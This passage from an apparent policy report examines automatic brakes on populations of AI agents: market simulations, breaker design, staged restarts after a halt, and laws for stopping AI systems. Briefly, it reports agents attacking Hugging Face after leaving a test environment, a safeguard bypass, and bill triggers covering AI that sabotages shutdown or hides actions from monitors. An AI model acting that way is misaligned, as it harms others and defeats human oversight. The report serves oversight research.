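3. An automatic risk check follows. Half the agents cut their holdings when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve them once the client has lost more than 15% from the portfolio's peak.
4. The agents trade, and their combined orders move prices.

Selling can lead to more selling here, because it lowers prices and raises volatility, and both can trigger more risk checks. The effect on the price grows with the square root of the outstanding imbalance between buying and selling, so four times the imbalance moves the price twice as far. Kohli built the underlying market from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large US shares and gave the agents control of 5% of it in the standard case.

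The main measure is tail liquidation. The agents cause a five-day fall larger than this in only 1% of five-day periods. It rose from 0.62% of the index when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. The speed of the agents' response was a large part of the problem, because tail liquidation was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a conventional automated adviser with the same views that reviewed each client only once a month.

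#### The fragility index

Kohli also looked for a number that would warn a regulator of this danger. The fragility index is

10,000 × Y × σ × √s / (1 − κ)

Here Y is an estimate of how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility, and s is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading as a fraction of normal daily volume. The feedback κ is the response of prices to the agents' trades multiplied by the response of the agents' trades to earlier price changes.

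For example, if Y is 1, σ is 1.2%, s is 4% and there is no feedback, the index is 24. If κ is 0.5, the index doubles to 48.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings, using the first half of each economy's five years to forecast tail liquidation in the second half. In the 80 economies held out for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in tail liquidation, while the agents' market share explained 23% and the concentration of model providers explained none. Leaving out the feedback term did not change this result.

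The average error was 0.39 percentage points, which is large compared with a typical tail liquidation of 0.87%. Because the index summarises years of trading, it would be more useful to a regulator for setting limits in advance than for deciding when to trip a brake.

#### What the interventions achieved

Kohli calls the brake the participation breaker. In the standard version, it trips when the agents' combined net orders exceed 20% of normal daily volume, and it limits them to 10% for that day. If the agents want to sell 30%, only a third of that goes through. They still hold more shares than their rules allow, so they may try to sell the rest later.

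Kohli ran each intervention on the same markets, clients and views as the standard case, so that any difference came from the intervention itself.

| Intervention | Change in tail liquidation | Days on which the breaker acted |
|---|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% | – |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | – |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | – |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | – |
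| Varied settings for the risk checks | −52% | – |
| Breaker: trips at 30%, limits to 15% | −27% | 10.2% |
| Breaker: trips at 20%, limits to 10% | −35% | 14.6% |
| Breaker: trips at 10%, limits to 5% | −59% | 54.4% |
| Spread trades, varied settings and the 20% breaker | −63% | 0.7% |

The strictest breaker acted on more than half of all days, which makes it closer to a standing rate limit than an emergency brake. When the breaker was combined with the other two measures, it rarely acted because they had already stopped the agents from selling all at once. It may still have contributed a lot to the 63% cut in tail liquidation, because that measure covers only the worst 1% of periods.

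The combination did not measurably harm clients. It also worked under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, with cuts of 59% to 70%. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, it reduced the extra fall they caused from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points, though the 2.5 figure is very uncertain. In the replay of 2008, however, the agents made the final low slightly shallower because they sold early and began buying again before the bottom.

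#### Why more model providers did not help

Kohli calculates that, with chatbot use as concentrated as in September 2026, the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors. Spreading clients evenly over many providers would raise that number only to about 3.5, because different companies' models already agree so much.

But the market-wide falls in the model happened because risk checks made agents sell everything together, not because the agents had similar views. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so similar views mostly move money between shares. Agents from ten providers still sell at the same time if they have the same risk rules.

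Spreading agents across more providers helps when one provider fails. Kohli simulated five days of false pessimism in a single provider's models. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by 0.19% when it served 10%. When the false information reached every provider, diversification made no difference.

#### Adding up trades without revealing them

A breaker on total trading needs figures from competing companies, which won't want to share their clients' trades. Kohli proposes secure aggregation, a method that reveals a sum but not its parts. Suppose three platforms have net sales of 5, 8 and −2. They agree on three random numbers that add up to zero, such as 40, −15 and −25, and each platform adds a different one of these to its own figure. They then report 45, −7 and −27. None of these reveals a platform's true figure, but they add up to the correct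 total of 11.

The platforms also add a little random noise, so that nobody can work out from the total whether it includes a particular client. With 10 million clients, the breaker worked as well on the noisy total as on the exact one. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, false trips caused by the noise made the breaker act on an extra 23 out of every 100 days, and the reduction in tail liquidation shrank from 41% to 24% in this set of simulations.

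This could solve part of the problem of building a signal from counts that different companies hold. But a platform can still report a false count, and hiding the individual counts makes a false one harder to find.

#### What the simulation can't show

Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. They never sell early in anticipation of the breaker tripping, so the simulation can't reveal a magnet effect. It also has no other traders who could steady prices by buying or profit from predicting the agents' sales. It moves in one-day steps, which leaves out anything that happens within minutes, and it covers only 20 large US shares.

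Kohli based the similarity of the agents' views on measurements of real models. But there is not yet large-scale data on how AI wealth managers trade, and Kohli had to assume their share of the market. The 63% therefore describes one model economy and is not a forecast. The more useful finding is that changing how agents act can matter more than changing which model they use. This held under the alternative assumptions and fits the history of portfolio insurance.

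### Who slows down first

A cap on total trading or traffic still leaves open how to divide it. Suppose three owners' agents send 600, 300 and 100 requests per minute, and the brake must cut the total from 1,000 to 800.

A proportional cut reduces each owner's requests by 20%, leaving 480, 240 and 80. It rewards owners who inflate their demand. If the largest owner starts sending 1,200 requests, the total is 1,600 and the brake halves everyone's requests. That owner gets 600 through, while the others drop to 150 and 50.

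An equal cap protects small owners. With a cap of 400 requests each, the three owners get 400, 300 and 100. But the largest owner can get more by posing as two owners with 300 requests each. To keep the total at 800, the brake would then have to lower the cap to about 233, and the two identities together would get about 467. An equal cap therefore requires verified owners, which open environments lack.

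Random selection needs no information about owners and treats everyone alike on average. Selecting agents can let far more tasks finish than selecting individual requests. Suppose the brake must cut traffic by 28.6%, each task needs 20 requests, and a refusal ends the task. If the brake refuses requests at random, only about one task in 840 gets all 20 through. If it pauses 28.6% of the agents instead, the other 71.4% can finish. Agents that retry would do better under random refusals, but they would also add load. Taking turns, as the districts of Newfoundland do, would keep the same agents from losing out every time.

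A brake can also select by priority, as Google's servers do when they refuse the least important requests first. Some services, such as hospitals or emergency dispatch, may need a full exemption, and so may the people dealing with the incident. Hugging Face used a language model to analyse the attack on its systems, and a halt that stopped such tools would slow the investigation.

Exemptions make the cut deeper for everyone else. If a brake must reduce total traffic by a fraction c, while a fraction e is exempt and a fraction u is out of reach, the rest must fall by

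c / (1 − e − u)

| Exempt | Out of reach | Cut for the rest, to reduce the total by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 28.6% |
| 30% | 14% | 35.7% |
| 50% | 14% | 55.6% |
| 66% | 14% | 100% |

In the last row, even stopping every remaining agent only just achieves the reduction. The calculation also assumes that agents the brake can't reach don't use the capacity that the others free up. If their traffic grows by half in the third row, from 14% to 21% of the original total, the rest must fall by 48.2%.

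Owners have a strong reason to claim an exemption, so the list of exempt owners would tend to grow. Exemptions by type of action may be harder to abuse than exemptions by type of owner. For example, a brake could slow new payments but let every agent read data and cancel orders, so nobody would have to decide whose business is essential. If exempt agents, such as a hospital's, share the fault that tripped the brake, they will also keep making the same mistake.

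### Stopping in the middle of a task

An abrupt halt can itself cause harm. An agent stopped mid-task may have booked a flight but not the hotel, moved only half the records to a new database, or sold one investment without buying its replacement. McEachran warns that a shutdown of AI tools could disrupt businesses around the world, and advises them to plan for one.

*The Law of Stop* explains that stopping a chemical plant suddenly can cause the release that the stop is meant to prevent, so trained operators shut it down in a set order. The equivalent for agents would be to stop at points where their work is in a consistent state, such as after both halves of a transfer are complete. Designers would have to mark these points in advance, because a brake outside the agent can't detect which steps are safe to interrupt.

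Letting agents continue to the next safe point gives them more time to do damage. In the example with 50 wrong payments per second, a ten-second delay would allow another 500. A brake could limit this by immediately refusing new payments and deletions and allowing only cleanup steps, such as saving work, releasing a reserved item or cancelling an order. It would still leave some tasks half done, such as a transfer whose second half is itself a payment.

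## Restarting after a halt

A halt postpones much of the work it blocks. The owners still want that work done, so it accumulates and may all return at once when the halt ends.

Suppose the booking service that can handle 50,000 requests a minute normally receives 40,000, and a brake stops them all for 30 minutes. If every request still needs an answer, 1.2 million are waiting at the end. If they all arrive in the first minute, on top of the usual traffic, the service receives almost 25 times what it can handle and the brake trips again. Even in a perfectly orderly return, only the spare capacity of 10,000 requests a minute is available for the backlog, so clearing it takes two hours. In general, recovery takes

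length of halt × normal traffic / (capacity − normal traffic)

A service that normally runs at 80% of capacity needs four minutes to clear the backlog from each minute of halt, and one that runs at 95% needs 19. Some requests disappear because people give up, but retries can add others and turn the surge after a restart into a metastable failure, which continues after its original cause is gone.

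### How grids reconnect customers

An electric heater switches itself on and off to hold a temperature. Suppose a district has 3,000 heaters that each run a third of the time. They normally switch on at different moments, so about 1,000 run at once. After a long outage every room is cold, and all 3,000 start when the power returns. Engineers call this extra demand cold load pickup.

*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) divides the extra demand when power returns into two phases. For a few seconds, motors and transformers draw a surge of current as they start. Thermostats then keep demand high for minutes to hours, starting at several times the normal level. An outage of only 10 minutes can raise demand significantly, according to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020). For planning, *Repair and Resource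 Scheduling in Unbalanced Distribution Systems using Neighborhood Search* (2018) assumes that reconnected customers draw twice their normal load and return to normal over an hour.

The extra demand also depends on how long customers have been without power. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) points out that an operator therefore can't know this demand before choosing the reconnection order.

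The restoration manual of PJM (2026), a grid operator in the eastern United States, describes how to rebuild supply after a major disturbance:

1. Power stations that need electricity to start get it before customers do.
2. Operators raise the frequency slightly above 60 Hz, which leaves room for it to fall.
3. They reconnect customers in small increments and keep the frequency between 59.75 and 61 Hz.
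4. If it falls to 59.5 Hz, they use reserves or disconnect customers again.

Automatic load shedding stays ready throughout the restart. PJM even counts it as up to half of the reserve that must cover the sudden loss of a large generator.

WECC, which coordinates grid reliability in western North America, approved stricter rules for automatic reconnection in 2003. Relays must wait at least 30 minutes after the frequency rises back above 59.95 Hz before they start reconnecting customers, and may then restore no more than 2% of load every five minutes. If the scheme has shed all five of its main blocks, about 31% of load, full reconnection takes about an hour and three-quarters.

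The pace is slow because the relays measure only frequency and can't detect whether generators and transmission lines are ready. By WECC's calculation, a 1% shortfall eventually lowers the frequency by 0.4 Hz. If a 2% block drew twice its normal load and no generator raised its output, the 4% shortfall would lower the frequency from 60 Hz towards 58.4 Hz. The first shedding relays act at 59.1 Hz, so the reconnection would trip the brake again. WECC prefers to have people reconnect customers where practical. But if the scheme has shed too much load and the frequency rises too high, relays reconnect some customers within 30 seconds.

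### How exchanges reopen

An exchange restarts trading with an auction. It can't easily let sellers back in blocks, because those who returned first might get better prices. During the halt, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executes none of them. It then finds the price at which the most shares can be traded and executes all the trades at that price.

Suppose three groups of buyers will pay up to $100 a share for 200 shares, up to $98 for 300 and up to $96 for 500. Sellers offer 400 shares at $96 or more, 200 at $98 or more and 300 at $100 or more.

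| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| $98 | 500 | 600 | 500 |
| $100 | 200 | 900 | 200 |

The exchange reopens at $98. Buyers who would have paid $100 pay $98, and sellers who would have accepted $96 receive $98. Orders get the same price whether they arrive early or late in the halt, so traders gain little by rushing. If the exchange had resumed normal trading instead, an early seller might have found only buyers offering $96.

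An auction works badly if too few buyers take part or if they can't judge what a share is worth, as happened on 24 August 2015, when trading in some securities paused repeatedly.

A shop whose customers use AI agents could use the method after a halt. It could collect orders for ten minutes and then allocate scarce stock by lottery, so that no agent benefits from ordering in the first second.

### How networks spread out returning clients

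In computer networks, no central party schedules the restart, so each client decides when to retry. Exponential backoff, which doubles the wait after each failure, isn't enough when thousands of clients fail at the same moment, because their waits all end together. Engineers therefore add jitter, a random variation in the wait.

Suppose 10,000 clients lose their connection at once, and the service can answer 500 requests per second. In the first version, every client waits exactly one second before retrying, then two, then four and so on. In the second, each client waits a random time up to the same length. For simplicity, each round ends before the next begins, and refusing requests uses none of the service's capacity.

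| Round | Longest wait | Identical waits: requests in the busiest second | Random waits: average requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| 3 | 4 seconds | 9,000 | 2,125 |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 8,500 | 813 |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 8,000 | 156 |

After 31 seconds, all the clients with random waits have an answer, but only 2,500 of those with identical waits do. Identical waits make clients retry in bursts, which overload the service and leave it idle in between.

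The waits can't keep doubling, so engineers usually cap them. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that clients may then keep retrying at the capped interval, and recommends also limiting the number of retries. For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine a fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, so any remaining overload follows a pattern that engineers can trace.

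Backoff can smooth a short spike in requests from any number of clients, but it can't fix a long overload caused by many independent ones. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) explains why with two examples. If a million people each visit a website about once a day, making each of them wait after a failure doesn't reduce the number of visits. But if a small group of programs each finish one request before starting the next, waiting does reduce the total. In a long overload, the postponed requests may even delay recovery, because they form a hidden queue.

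AI agents could fit either example. An agent that works through one task at a time sends fewer requests when it has to wait, but an owner who launches a new agent for every incoming task keeps adding load no matter how long each agent waits.

### Cloud outages that outlasted their cause

On 12 June 2025, a faulty policy update crashed Service Control, the system that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised and within quota. The update reached every region within seconds. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

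Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, including us-central1 in Iowa, the many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed to read. Google calls this a "herd effect" and acknowledges that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff. Engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

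Amazon Web Services' (AWS's) *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) traces the outage of 20 October 2025 to a software fault that erased the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The fault occurred at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, and engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am. But EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, did not fully recover until 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours later.

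A management system keeps a lease on each physical server in EC2 and has to check in with it every few minutes. These checks rely on the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during its outage. When the database recovered, the management system tried to renew them across the whole fleet. AWS describes what followed as "congestive collapse". There were so many leases that renewal attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

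Engineers had no recovery procedure for this situation. At 4:14 am, after trying other measures, they throttled incoming work and restarted selected machines in the management system, which emptied those machines' queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 am.

The backlog then moved to the next system, which had to send delayed network settings to the virtual machines. It fell behind at 6:21 am and caught up at 10:36 am. Some new machines entered service before their settings arrived, so automated health checks failed and took working equipment out of service. Engineers turned off part of that automation at 9:36 am and began to relax the throttles at 11:23 am. AWS now plans to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue.

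Google restarted more cautiously after a data centre in its London region lost power on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reports that work redirected from the failed zone first overloaded the two neighbouring ones. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 am local time, but engineers held back services that would have slowed the recovery of storage devices. They waited until 11:45 am, more than three hours after the power returned, to begin readmitting traffic gradually. The backlogs cleared smoothly, and Google's services were available again 26 minutes later, apart from some virtual machines.

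### What paused agents would resume with

No published experiment has restarted a large population of AI agents after a halt, so designers have to infer the requirements from other fields. The closest evidence is the ContinuityBench test, in which random delays let an overloaded backup recover, but it involved 100 requests and no paused agents. Anthropic brought back two withdrawn models in stages in June and July 2026, following a government order, but this was not a test of restarting a population of agents. Tomašev and colleagues call for "safe resumption procedures" after an unwarranted interruption but do not describe any.

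An agent may be paused partway through a transaction, such as after booking a flight but before booking a hotel. To continue safely, it needs a saved record of the steps it has completed, their confirmation numbers and any action whose outcome it still has to check. The record should also list the agent's helper agents, or it might launch new ones while the old ones resume the same work.

The agent's information may be out of date as well. The AWS outage began with this kind of error. A program checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but ran so slowly that an even newer list was in place by the time it applied its own. An agent should therefore check a price or a stock level immediately before acting on it, because a check at the end of the halt isn't enough if the agent then queues for another hour.

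Some tasks will no longer be worth doing, such as booking a table for a dinner that has already started. Owners could give each task an expiry time when they assign it, and agents could ask for confirmation before resuming an irreversible action. Dropping unwanted tasks would also shorten the recovery. If half of the 1.2 million requests at the booking service were unwanted, the backlog would clear in one hour instead of two.

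Agents' credentials may also have expired during the halt. If credentials last ten minutes, a 30-minute halt invalidates all of them, and every agent then needs a new one at the same time. During the AWS outage, credentials expired on some machines in a data-analysis service. Its automation tried to replace the machines, but EC2 couldn't launch new ones. AWS repaired the last affected clusters at 4:05 am the next day, more than 14 hours after EC2 had recovered. Operators should therefore restore the service that issues credentials first, much as PJM supplies power stations before households.

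### Releasing agents in stages

Suppose 10,000 paused agents normally send one request a minute each to a service that can handle 12,500. After the halt, each agent sends three a minute for ten minutes while it updates its information and permissions. This surge is the equivalent of cold load pickup, although nobody has measured how large it is for AI agents.

| Release | Requests in the busiest minute | Time from first to last release |
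|---|---|---|
| All agents at once | 30,000 | none |
| 1,000 agents every 5 minutes | 14,000 | 45 minutes |
| 1,000 agents every 10 minutes | 12,000 | 90 minutes |

With five minutes between blocks, the service handles the first eight but becomes overloaded at the ninth, so a restart can look successful until it is nearly complete. Releasing each block only after traffic from the previous one has settled would be safer than following a fixed timetable.

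Starting with a lower rate limit could also prevent the overload. If each agent could send only one request a minute, all 10,000 could return together, and their updates would take 30 minutes instead of ten. But if the fault that caused the halt is still there, releasing agents in blocks means that only the first 1,000 repeat the mistake, and the operator can stop them before releasing the rest. A cautious operator would use both measures.

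Random order is a sensible default because it spreads out agents that would otherwise all resume at the announced time. The operator could derive each agent's place from its identity number, so that engineers can reconstruct the order, as with Amazon's fixed offsets. It may be better to restart agents with half-finished transactions first, because they can tie up reserved seats or locked records. The operator could also prioritise by urgency. During its outage, AWS held back background jobs to favour requests that needed an immediate answer.

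The brake also has to stay active during the restart, as load shedding does at PJM. In the example, the operator could stop releasing agents at 12,000 requests a minute and pause the newest block again at 12,500. A trigger based on how fast traffic rises would need a different setting then, because a normal restart also makes traffic rise quickly.

Restarting in stages is harder when several companies control the agents. If five model providers each release a tenth of their agents at 3 pm, a service they all use receives all five groups at once. The companies would need a shared timetable, or the service would have to limit how many agents it admits at a time.

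Operators should also rehearse the restart. PJM's yearly restoration training for its staff includes exercises. AWS, which had no procedure for recovering its leases, is now building tests of lease recovery.

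## What current and proposed law says about stopping AI systems

As of December 2026, no known law provides for an automatic brake on AI agents. A few laws allow somebody to stop an AI system, but a person or company has to decide each time. Most of these laws target one system or one company's service. When the US government wanted to halt two AI models in June 2026, it used export controls.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

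On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

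Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, describes both sides' positions in *The Law of Stop*. The government cited national security and a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards, but it disclosed no specific finding and did not publish the directive. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

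Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Like a population-level brake, the withdrawal cut off every agent that relied on the two models, whoever owned it, without anyone having to accuse those agents of wrongdoing. But officials made the decision, they were reacting to a weak safeguard instead of an aggregate measure, and agents could carry on with other companies' models.

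A week before the directive, the president signed Executive Order 14,409 on AI innovation and security. It directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. It does not give anyone the power to halt a deployed model, and its section on the framework expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The order assigns AI security tasks to five senior officials but names no lead. According to Perez, none of the five was involved in stopping Anthropic's models.

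### Laws that already provide for a stop

Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. Perez counted a stop requirement as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the ability to halt. Seven instruments had a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content.

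The count depends on some debatable choices. Perez left out laws on activities that merely use AI, such as vehicle codes, and counted orders to end a legal violation if complying might mean switching the system off. The survey is probably not exhaustive, and several of the enacted laws were not yet in force.

Only the EU, Vietnam and one of the Korean laws provide for stopping a running system. The other laws act on a service or on permission to use it. In California, for example, a company must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has modified the system so that it can no longer label its output, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

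| Provision | Who can stop it | What stops | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer | One high-risk system | The overseer's judgement |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Its own use of a high-risk system | Reason to think that normal use may present a risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | A high-risk system on the market | A finding that the system breaks the rules |
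| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A general-purpose model on the market | The Commission's own assessment |
| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | A developer's, provider's or user's system | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | The developer, the provider or a state agency | One system | A serious incident |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems (those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or education) to design them so that a human overseer can bring them "to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, and it doesn't allow public authorities to operate this stop control.

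An authority can instead require a company to withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to 15 working days to do so. The deadline for reporting a serious incident is usually 15 days, or two days for the most urgent kinds. These periods suit defective products, but they would be too long to stop an overload that develops in minutes.

Article 26 works faster because the organisation using the system must suspend it as soon as there is reason to suspect a risk, then inform the supplier and the authority. But the organisation relies on the supplier's instructions and usually can't inspect the model. None of the three has to confirm that the system has stopped running.

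The Commission's power over general-purpose models has the widest reach. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which could affect every agent in the EU that uses it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But if agents built on five companies' models were all making the same mistake, the Commission would need to act against each company separately.

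The 2020 Korean provision is closer to an emergency brake because an agency can demand a shutdown when it sees imminent harm, without finding that anyone broke a rule. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the government can recommend, but not require, that developers build an emergency shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a system that doesn't have one. Any central agency can make the demand of the developer, the provider or the user, so it is unclear who acts first.

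Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation. It also funds research into how the older law's emergency shutdown might work.

None of the seven instruments fully describes how a stop ends. Perez found no rules on the order in which to halt the parts of an agentic system, and only one that partly covers what to preserve. That rule, from China, requires a provider to store its records when it stops a service because of a major security threat.

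### Automatic triggers for single users

Someone must decide to use each of these powers. The numerical triggers that rule-makers have set apply to individual users. Under a Chinese technical document, AI services are to suspend anyone who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have paused a companion chatbot after a user's second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours. A human moderator would have reviewed the conversation before the chatbot could resume. The bill specified a signal, a threshold, an action and a condition for restarting, but it covered only one conversation at a time.

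Companies are moving towards automatic stops, though no law requires them. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures would cover OpenAI's own agents. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI include commitments to delay or withhold a dangerous model, but no commitment to be able to stop one that is already running.

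### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. It would be the first American law to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or "use pattern", and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, who would write the detailed rules, would also have to consider requiring milder measures such as throttling.

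The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
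- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

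Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, 25 days at the maximum would equal a full year's revenue from the system. A successful challenge would end a stop, but the bill has no other rule for when a stop ends.

Two of its powers could form part of a population-level brake. Throttling a model would slow all the agents that use it, and suspending a "use pattern" could stop agents with different owners from doing the same dangerous thing. But someone would have to order either measure, and the order would bind only the company whose system was involved in the incident.

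The definition of an incident is a bigger obstacle. In the insurance example, shopping agents all rush to the cheapest seller, but each is pursuing the goal its user gave it. Nothing in the definition's list of incidents clearly covers that, however much the market swings. The list also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue over whether the attack would have counted. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

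The bill would probably not cover open-weight models that people download and run at home, because it applies to companies that provide a hosted service or something similar and exempts personal and non-commercial use.

### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill 5417 among the proposals that would require AI kill switches, and say some of these proposals would let officials order the switches to be used. On 24 September, Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require AI developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Neither bill, as these sources describe them, deals with brakes on whole populations of agents.

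*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in mid-September that Congress was unlikely to vote on AI regulation soon. In May, the British MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, according to Computer Weekly.

California's executive order of 18 September 2026 calls for recommendations but does not give anyone the power to stop an AI system. *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom directed the state's Government Operations Agency to implement recent AI oversight laws faster. Five days later, Newsom named four experts to advise on the recommendations. One proposal under consideration would require companies to develop an emergency shutoff for their most capable models (*Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance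 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight*, 2026). It is still undecided who could use the shutoff, on what evidence and for how long.

The order revives part of a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. That bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every modified version under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

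California requires developers to report certain incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade controls. A New York law with a similar duty takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers must tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law gives the authority power to stop the model.

### Stopping a whole class of machines

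Outside AI, regulators sometimes stop a whole class of machines before anyone knows the cause of a failure. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. The US order covered every aircraft of the type in the country's airspace, whether or not it had shown a fault, but let those already in the air land.

The US regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Corrected aircraft could return whether or not the accident investigation was complete. A brake for AI agents could use the same rule, although it would need to act in minutes instead of days.

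Courts may object to a stop that ignores differences in risk between the things it stops. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the suspension as a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with another that had the same effect. The district court treated this as contempt, but an appeals court disagreed.

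The owner of agents halted by a brake could make a similar complaint, since the brake would not have assessed each agent individually. The drilling case doesn't settle how a court would respond. A ten-minute slowdown of all agents is far less burdensome than a six-month ban, and a published threshold would at least give the measure parameters.

### What stopped AI systems in past incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Perez developed the coding rules on 80 incidents, fixed them, and then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. Perez registered the procedure for settling disagreements before applying it to the full set. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

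In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. A withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count. The other 241 stopped in five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

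In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a means of stopping was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but required something that was missing. Perez found that the missing element was legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and technology in 126.

The result was reversed for agentic systems, where authority was missing in five cases and technology in 30. But most of the 30 were vehicles and robots, and only six were software agents. The study therefore contains little evidence about the software agents that would make up an agent ecosystem. Its categories also did not separate stops triggered by an aggregate measure from other stops.

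The coding by language models adds uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement between the two models was 0.46 on what had stopped the system, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 63% agreement. It was only 0.32 on feasibility. Perez settled disagreements by the registered procedure, but two models can agree on a wrong answer. Perez therefore rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mainly from the harder ones, and found that five needed correction.

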